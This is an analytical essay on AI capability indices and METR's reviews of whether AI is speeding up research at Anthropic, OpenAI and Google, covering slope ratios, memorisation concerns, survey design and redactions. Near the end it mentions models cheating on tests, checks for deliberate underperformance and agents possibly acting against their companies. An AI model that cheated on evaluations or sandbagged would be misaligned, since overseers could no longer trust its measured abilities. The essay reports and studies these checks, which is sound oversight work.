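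Fitting both p and q in a straight-line conversion corrects either error, because p absorbs a shift and q absorbs a stretch. The 161 in *How good is Mythos?* should therefore be unaffected, but such an error could still distort a conversion that matched the two scales at only one model. The slope ratios are also unaffected, because shifts and stretches cancel out of them. Extrapolation is a bigger concern for the fitted line, because Mythos Preview has a higher AECI score than any earlier Claude model on Anthropic's chart.

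Todd presented the public and private indices as two versions with different results and asked which to trust. A reader replied that the converted figure came from Anthropic's own AECI data, which Naam had only put on a scale that included OpenAI's and Google's models. This objection is correct, because if Anthropic's private tests overstated Mythos Preview's ability, the converted score would be inflated too. The conversion therefore can't serve as an independent check.

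The estimates from public benchmarks are a better check because they leave out the private tests. But Anthropic ran the public ones too, and at least one of the scores is suspect. *How good is Mythos?* reports that OpenAI found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that a model should score at most about 84% without luck, memorisation or cheating. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the flawed problems. Replacing that benchmark with SWE-bench Pro doesn't remove the doubt, since Anthropic's detector gave a higher median probability of memorisation for SWE-bench Pro (42%) than for SWE-bench Verified (35%). Anthropic says memorisation is not a primary explanation for the improvement. Without SWE-bench Pro, the estimate of 161.5 would be 0.9 points lower.

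### One jump, two baselines

Epoch AI's general index had no entry for Mythos Preview on September 1, 2026, though Epoch AI did give the model a cybersecurity score. The model's general score of about 161 therefore remains an outside estimate.

Epoch AI has scored enough Claude models to repeat Anthropic's analysis with public data. Nine models, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, each set a new high for Anthropic on the public index. A straight line through their scores rises by 14.0 points a year, close to the 13.6 on AECI. The table compares later models with this Claude trend and with Epoch AI's industry trend, which runs through record-setting reasoning models from all developers.

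| Model | Released in 2026 | Public ECI (90% interval) | Distance from the Claude trend | Distance from the industry trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 155.0 (153.3 to 156.6) | 1.9 above | 2.2 below |
| Mythos Preview | April 7 (announced) | About 161, outside estimate | 5.6 above | 1.5 above |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 155.9 (154.1 to 157.7) | 0.1 above | 3.9 below |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 157.7 (155.6 to 159.8) | 0.3 above | 3.8 below |
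| Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) | 4.6 above | 0.5 above |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7) | 2.0 above | 2.1 below |

The private and public results nearly match when compared with the trend across earlier Claude models. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the trend on AECI and 5.6 points above it on the public scale. The converted score reuses Anthropic's data, but the two estimates from public benchmarks put the model 4.9 and 6.1 points above the trend. Opus 4.7 is close to the trend on both indices.

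The jump disappears in a comparison with the whole industry, because Anthropic had been behind. In April 2026 the Claude trend was about four points below the industry trend, a lag of about three and a half months. Mythos Preview closed that gap and scored slightly above the industry trend. Anthropic's chart showed only Claude models, so readers could not tell that other developers had already made much of the same progress. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, scores 161.7.

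The jump above the Claude trend is probably real. Mythos Preview is 5.6 points above the line fitted to the nine earlier models. Based on their scatter, the next model would fall within 3.7 points of that line 95% of the time if the trend continued. Mythos Preview's own score is uncertain by about three points, though, so the true jump could be much smaller. *How good is Mythos?* also notes that it dated Mythos Preview by its announcement and other models by their general release, which makes Mythos Preview look further ahead.

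### Changes in the public index

The public scores also change after publication. After GPT-6 Astra came out, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Jaeho Lee) put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 points. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had it at 166. Allowing for rounding, the score had risen by between one and three points. Two points are about seven weeks of progress at the industry's usual rate, and more than the gap between Mythos Preview and the industry trend.

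Epoch AI fits all the scores in its public index together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported nine new benchmarks from the month before, in areas including agentic work and cybersecurity, and 13 more since then, seven of which feed into the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the method with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Because of these changes, comparisons between a private index and the public one should use public scores that were all taken on the same date.

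Public indices can also disagree with each other. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra two points above Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. The indices use different units, but that should not change the order of the models. If two public indices can rank two leading models in opposite orders, a private index that disagrees with a public one about their order is weak evidence of a problem with the developer's tests.

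### Five explanations and the later models

Todd's best guess was that AECI contains more agentic and coding tasks, while progress at the top of the public index depends more on mathematics. Todd noted that METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks, track AECI well. That relationship implied a horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, but the longest task in METR's suite at the time was 30 hours long.

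Claude models usually do better on coding tests than their general scores predict. A steady advantage raises every Claude model's score by a similar amount, so it shifts the trend line up without bending it. A bend would require the advantage to grow suddenly with Mythos Preview, and the public tests provide limited support for that. *How good is Mythos?* found the model about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro. On OSWorld, where models operate a computer, it was on the trend, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 82%, compared with 82.7% for GPT-5.5. The jump above the Claude trend is also about the same size on both indices, so a different mix of tasks would explain little.

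Anthropic's catching up better explains the difference between the two charts. If that explanation is right, Anthropic's best models should reach the industry trend and then stay near it, and so far they have. Fable 5 was half a point above the trend in June, and Opus 5 was two points below it in July. In October, Mantell and Stewart ranked Opus 5.5 joint first with GPT-6 Astra. By the time Hong published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), those two models had the highest public scores.

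That account doesn't explain how Anthropic caught up so quickly. Todd suggested an unusually large training run, because Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which could mean that it was about five times as large. If so, the largest models should show a single step up while smaller ones stay on the old trend, as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did. Fable 5 was 4.6 points above the Claude trend, which also fits if it belongs to the same larger class as Mythos Preview. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 fit less well, since the Opus models had moved above their old trend by July and were joint first by October. Anthropic may have made them larger or used the bigger models to help train them. The two explanations are compatible, since a larger training run could have been how Anthropic caught up.

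Tuning to the private tests has the least support. If Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview in ways that mainly helped on its own benchmarks, AECI should show a much bigger jump than the public benchmarks do, and it doesn't. Memorised answers to public tests could have hidden the difference by inflating the public estimates, but this would require two separate distortions of about the same size. Some further reassurance comes from Epoch AI, which does not rely only on developers' own results and placed Fable 5 slightly higher than outsiders had placed Mythos Preview two months earlier. This shows that Anthropic could build a model of that ability, though not that Mythos Preview had reached it in April.

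The explanation with the largest consequences is that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. Anthropic itself attributed the gains to human research and, according to *Section 2*, gave four reasons:

- It could trace the gains to specific advances by people.
- The index reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any help came from earlier models.
- A fourfold rise in productivity, which staff had reported, does not make progress four times as fast.
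- Early reports of large gains due to AI did not hold up when Anthropic investigated them.

Outsiders can't check the first and last reasons, because the details are private. Anthropic also held its conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. But Todd's arithmetic supports the third reason. AECI rose by about six months' worth of progress in two months, three times the usual speed, while Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold rise in productivity would less than double the speed of progress. Todd thought the true productivity gain was nearer 1.6 times, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. Either productivity gain could account for only part of the jump.

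The second reason is less comforting because it implies that the effects of Mythos Preview would appear only in its successors. Opus 4.7 came out too soon to test this well, but the models released by October allow a better test. If Anthropic's models had kept improving at 28.8 points a year, the lower of its two rates after the break, their scores would have risen from 161 in April to about 166 in June and 177 in late October. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. In October, Fable 5.1 scored 166 and Opus 5.5 matched GPT-6 Astra's September score of 166. Changes to the public scale could explain a few points, but not a shortfall of around ten. The later releases therefore look like a step up followed by growth at no more than the usual rate.

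The public index does not rule out a smaller acceleration. Progress 1.2 times as fast would add only about 1.4 points in six months, which is well within the error on a single model's score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI is already speeding up the company's work, and an effect of this size would be consistent with the index. Released models can also lag behind internal ones, so METR's later refit with unreleased models is relevant.

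Both indices also leave out much of what researchers do. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found after 2024 is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have focused their training. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks have the same bias, agreement between AECI and ECI would mostly confirm progress on tasks that software can check.

### Google DeepMind's index

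Google DeepMind's case resembles Anthropic's, but the company described it more cautiously. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development but not significantly accelerating it end to end. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon was above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

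The public index is consistent with this. A straight line through the five versions of Gemini Pro released between March 2025 and February 2026 rises by about 13 points a year and would reach about 164 in mid-October. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. With only five earlier models and a gap of eight months since the last one, a two-point difference is well within the range of chance, and the revisions that raised Fable 5.1's score could account for all of it. Epoch AI's industry trend, extended to the same date, gives about 167. Like Mythos Preview, Gemini 4 Argon looks better against its own company's record than against the industry's. Mantell and Stewart say Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February.

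Google's explanation also resembles Todd's suggestion of a larger training run for Mythos Preview. However, Google's claim of no significant acceleration needs other evidence, because the index could keep rising at the same rate even if AI did more of the research while people or computing power contributed less.

### OpenAI's index

In November 2026, OpenAI added its own index, the "OpenAI ECI". *Research acceleration* (2026) lists it among the outputs of OpenAI's research, alongside lines of code changed and experiments. Of the three, only the index is directly relevant to research acceleration.

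The public scores of the same company's models provide a comparison:

| Model | Released | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1, later 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's models gained about 13 points a year, using the later score. GPT-6 Astra then added four points in about eight weeks, a rate of 26 points a year. With the break at GPT-5.6 Sol, the slope ratio is about 2. The same kind of calculation gave 4.28 for Mythos Preview, and both results are weak because each relies on only one model after the break. Rounding alone would allow a ratio between about 1.5 and 2.5 for OpenAI.

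An upward bend at GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's index would agree with Epoch AI's index but conflict with the Artificial Analysis index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The type of task probably contributes to this disagreement, since GPT-6 Astra's biggest lead on Epoch AI's indices is in mathematics. To tell whether a bend reflected real acceleration or the mix of tasks, an outsider would need the share of mathematics and coding in OpenAI's index, along with OpenAI's scores for several of its released models and ideally for some of its rivals' models.

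In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam questions whether such indices, public or private, are a good guide to research ability. Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the lengths of real tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading public models in September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

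Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which first converts an index score into a time horizon. Some tasks that staff give a model may also be impossible for anyone to complete. But the gap is too large for a high index score to replace a measurement of real work. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee.

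## Reviews by outsiders with access to internal data

Outsiders need the developer's own records to check private grading or unreleased models. In 2026 METR completed three reviews of what Anthropic reports about AI doing AI research, each with access to non-public evidence. METR worked mostly from documents and correspondence for the first review. Its staff spent eleven weeks with internal data for the third, but Anthropic let them publish much less of what they had seen.

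### The February 2026 risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated by then, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examines how much that survey could show.

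The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who put the chance at 1% or 45% would both have chosen this answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

METR also thought the survey could nudge staff towards low answers. Staff read at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next risk level in or out, and one label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 people at first gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations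 and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But even without pressure, following up only on the worrying answers can only reduce their number.

The private correspondence also exposed an error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. One answer out of 16 does not change the conclusion, but nobody could have found the mistake from the public report. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which dropped its objection to the error because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

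METR also objected more broadly to the threshold itself. AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not replaced its researchers, even though progress had become much faster.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely for reasons outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating an important field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared capability index results and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but insufficient. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Public evidence supported Anthropic's low-risk finding better than its internal evidence did,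 but evidence from public use doesn't exist for a model the company hasn't released.

METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency, the computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. This measure has no maximum score, so it remains useful after models saturate task suites.

### Just under a factor of two

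Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production codebases. Anthropic also said in the report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less definite in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

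The public wording was literally consistent with that number, but no measure of research speed is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, for example, the true value would have a 46% chance of being above two. Anthropic thought its estimate leaned high, which would reduce that chance, but not enough for readers to assume the true value was comfortably below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

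Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the reviews, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

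In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, about twelve weeks after the risk report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the risk report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

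### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

On the same day, METR published its fullest review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any speedup was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves.

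Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's index, AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In April, Anthropic had calculated almost the same ratio, 1.86, with the trend changing at Opus 4.5, but it had far fewer later models to test the new trend. The two estimates are not independent, because METR used Anthropic's index and scores.

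The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. Other analysis choices, such as different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, produced ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The difficulty assumption matters because recent models differ mainly on the hardest tasks, and the harder those tasks are assumed to be relative to the rest, the more progress solving them represents. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so AECI alone can't establish that progress has doubled in speed. METR's judgement also depended on evidence that it could not publish.

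When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two readings of the drop:

- Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. The company would then have started from a higher level in October 2025, and 1.9 would overstate its acceleration.
- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Data from the other companies would then distort the comparison, and the higher ratio could still be right.

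Testing old and new models from several companies on freshly written tasks would help decide between these readings. The second reading would become more likely if scores fell more for other companies' models than for Claude models. The first would become more likely if the older Claude models did better than their AECI scores predict.

### What the unreleased models add

A single large improvement can look like faster growth for several months. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. The table compares its total gain after a one-off jump of six points with its total gain if the growth rate doubled. Six points is about the size of Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude trend.

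| Time since the change began | Old rate plus a six-point jump | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13.5 points | 15 points |
| 12 months | 21 points | 30 points |
| 18 months | 28.5 points | 45 points |

The two differ by less than the usual error on one model's score at six months, but by nine points at twelve months. The newest models are therefore the most informative, and many of them are unreleased.

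Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models are too high to fit the simplest alternative to acceleration, which is that progress jumped once with Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the old rate. With public models alone, one could argue for that alternative. The internal models also raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. That increase is well within the margin of error, so the internal models matter more for the shape of the trend than for the size of the ratio.

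METR had to decide how to date models that were never publicly released. It used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Consistent dating is important because, at 29 points a year, a two-month gap between internal use and public release amounts to about five points. Dating old models by public release and new ones by internal use would make recent growth look too fast.

Progress may also have combined a jump with faster growth. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's published graph with different trend lines, using charts made with Claude Opus 5.5. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data well. If the faster growth began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.69. Dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

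The public index gives a lower figure for released models. The trend line through Anthropic's earlier record-setting models was at about 149 points in mid-October 2025 and rising by 14 points a year. A year later, the best Claude models scored 166, a gain of 17 points, or about 1.2 times the earlier yearly rate. If the latest score is off by up to three points, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4. The ratio may be too low because the earlier trend line includes Opus 4.6, which came out after October 2025 and could already have benefited from faster growth. Upward revisions to the public scale could make it too high.

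| Data and method | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Public index, released Claude models, rough calculation | 1.2 |
| AECI, all developers' models (METR) | 1.4 |
| AECI, jump at Mythos Preview, then faster growth (dprkay) | 1.63 to 1.69 |
| AECI, before the recent internal models (Mowshowitz) | 1.7 |
| AECI, with unreleased models and one bend (METR) | 1.9 |

The lead of unreleased models can't explain the whole difference between 1.2 and 1.9, because Anthropic's ratio was already about 1.7 without the newest of them. AECI's private benchmarks may also contribute. Anthropic could test this by publishing AECI scores for its released models with and without the private benchmarks.

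### The dispute over the late-2025 bend

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The blogger nostalgebraist, on the running comment page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), responded to the November review with a different explanation. Progress across the industry roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and nostalgebraist attributes that speedup almost entirely to OpenAI. Anthropic's trend did not speed up until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's speedup is visible in the ordinary public index, without AECI or unreleased models.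 Because each company sped up once, at different times, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup could not be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, which arrived later there than at OpenAI. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed.

OpenAI's earlier bend is useful evidence because coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused it. If a new training method could double OpenAI's rate of progress without much help from AI, it could have done the same for Anthropic. OpenAI's later record also fits this explanation, since its models' public scores show no sign of a bend in late 2025. If coding agents had become good enough by then to double the speed of AI research, OpenAI should have benefited too, unless Anthropic's agents were much better or its staff used them more effectively.

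The timing is a difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with a reasoning mode, in February 2025, about eight months before the bend, so the explanation works only if Anthropic greatly expanded reinforcement learning later that year. METR's finding on compute rules out the possibility that total training compute suddenly grew faster. But Anthropic could have moved compute from other training to reinforcement learning, or learned to use it better, without changing the growth of the total.

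The evidence from the unreleased models is also inconclusive. It counts against a single jump, but nostalgebraist proposes a lasting change in the growth rate, which would also produce high scores for the newest models.

METR's position allows for both causes, since its 80% figure applies to October 2026 and not to the start of the bend. Cotra thinks several factors may have raised the pace at first, but that AI is the main reason it remains high. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Anthropic would need more and more research effort to keep up the faster pace. OpenAI is again the counterexample because, according to nostalgebraist, its progress stayed on its steeper line long after 2024, even though the first year or so of that period came before strong coding agents.

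Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, not from greater research effort, but still credits AI with most of the speed-up. Davidson thinks people who doubt that AI drove the acceleration should conclude that research effort yields more progress than they had thought, because something has to explain the faster pace. That would matter later if AI did greatly increase research effort.

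Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause as well. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI help. By Dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the review named hiring as a leading factor. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

Cotra's calculation shows how much help AI would have to provide to be the main cause. The steps are:

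- A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer's methods use that compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That range follows if better methods supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using 2 to 3.
- Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and computing power is fixed, research speed rises with the square root of labour. Labour would therefore have to be 4 to 9 times as productive.
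- Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the requirement further. Cotra puts it at about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic staff had reported informally that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it only weakly supports METR's estimate because METR treated the staff reports as very loose evidence. The square root is also an assumption. If experiments depended more on computing power than on labour, a doubling would require a much larger gain, and AI would be a less likely explanation for it.

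METR's slope ratio also differs from research acceleration, which compares progress with what it would be without AI. If the growth rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, and research acceleration would be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. For METR's other plausible ratios, 1.3 and 3, research acceleration would be about 1.2 and 2.1. These figures would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025. Anthropic's August wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", could therefore have been true of research acceleration even if its models were improving twice as fast as before. Anthropic's policy threshold concerns the growth rate, so a research acceleration below 2 does not show that the company is below the threshold.

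### Redactions and terms of access

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November reviews. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. In the full assessment, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

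METR's terms varied between its reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms for reviewing another part of the August report.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | Extra documents and answers to questions | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
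| August report, misalignment | The internal report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| August report, automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Redaction | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| Acceleration in October 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Redaction, and refusal of individual requests | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

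The earlier reviews had no redactions partly because METR had narrower access. It worked from survey questions and summaries, so it had fewer trade secrets to reveal. According to Brinsa, METR controlled its methods and conclusions in the fullest review, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company's solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious reason, since a report on the dangers of faster AI progress could itself speed up that progress.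 Withholding the details also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions the safety argument justifies.

A committee of the UK Parliament also failed to get the missing evidence. In a December 4 letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Anthropic supplied the data behind the estimate, so its agreement is not a second check.

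METR disclosed several things that could have affected its independence. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it future access if it criticised redactions. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

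Readers can check part of the argument by redrawing the AECI graph, as dprkay did, and comparing released models with the public index. But they have to trust Anthropic for the scores of unreleased models and METR for the reasons behind the 80% share. They also have to trust METR's finding that no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, was holding back progress, because Anthropic redacted that analysis.

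METR has been willing to report unwelcome findings, which is some reason to trust it. It faulted the February survey and said that Anthropic had understated its acceleration in August. But METR may still have misinterpreted the hidden evidence. It says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and some of its staff disagreed with the main conclusion. Cotra (2026) argues more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that safety standards can't develop if they depend on opaque judgement. A second team could test METR's judgement without revealing the evidence by examining the same records separately and publishing its own estimate.

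### Reviews of other developers

METR has also used internal information from OpenAI to assess a model's capabilities, though on a smaller scale. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave the company an assurance checklist of questions about things that could make test results misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the measured capabilities. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. These checks address weak testing and deliberate underperformance, two causes of misleading scores that are hard to tell apart from public results. However, METR had to rely on OpenAI to answer the checklist accurately.

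In February and March 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is about the danger that AI agents working inside these companies might act against them, so it does not estimate research acceleration. But the companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's collection of METR's posts, adds that the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR reported that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

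The same kind of access would have strengthened the autumn review of Anthropic. METR could have run a sample of AECI's private benchmarks on the unreleased models and compared the results with Anthropic's scores. It could also have run public benchmarks on those models to compare them with other developers' models.

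## Records and surveys of daily research work

Developers also publish figures on their agents' and staff's daily work. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete the tasks researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents finished, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Two days after OpenAI's post, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. A model with a 27-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, so it should easily complete a three-hour task. The two figures therefore seem to conflict.

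A rough calculation puts the two sources on the same scale. OpenAI's agents also finished 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of the two bands (2.8 and 5.7 hours), reaches 50% success at about 2.2 hours, a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. In March the agents had finished 23% and 13% of tasks in the same bands, which gives a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months on METR's. These are loose estimates, because each curve uses only two points and the March horizon lies outside both bands. But they suggest that the two sources differ far more in how long a task agents can handle than in how fast that length is growing.

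### Why agents do worse on real tasks

Much of the gap may arise because the measures are based on different people's working time. METR found that insiders were 5 to 18 times faster than paid contractors on its own code. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours, a range that includes 2.2 hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the company's code, this difference alone could explain the gap. But some of METR's tasks may need little knowledge of a particular project, and an insider would save less time on those.

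Researchers' requests are also less clear-cut than METR's checkable tasks. A request may depend on an earlier conversation or turn out to be impossible, and an agent can fail because it misunderstands what the researcher wanted.

OpenAI also has to estimate how long each task would take a person, since nobody does the task by hand. Some tasks that would take a person 20 hours will be misplaced in the two-to-four-hour band and lower its success rate. Errors in the other direction put easy tasks in the longer band and raise its rate. These errors make the two bands' success rates look closer than they are.

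In September, OpenAI said it used an agentic classifier, an AI system that examines the record of a task, to judge whether the agent succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Outsiders don't know how many tasks OpenAI left out, or how often researchers would agree with the classifier. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures, so they do not continue the September series.

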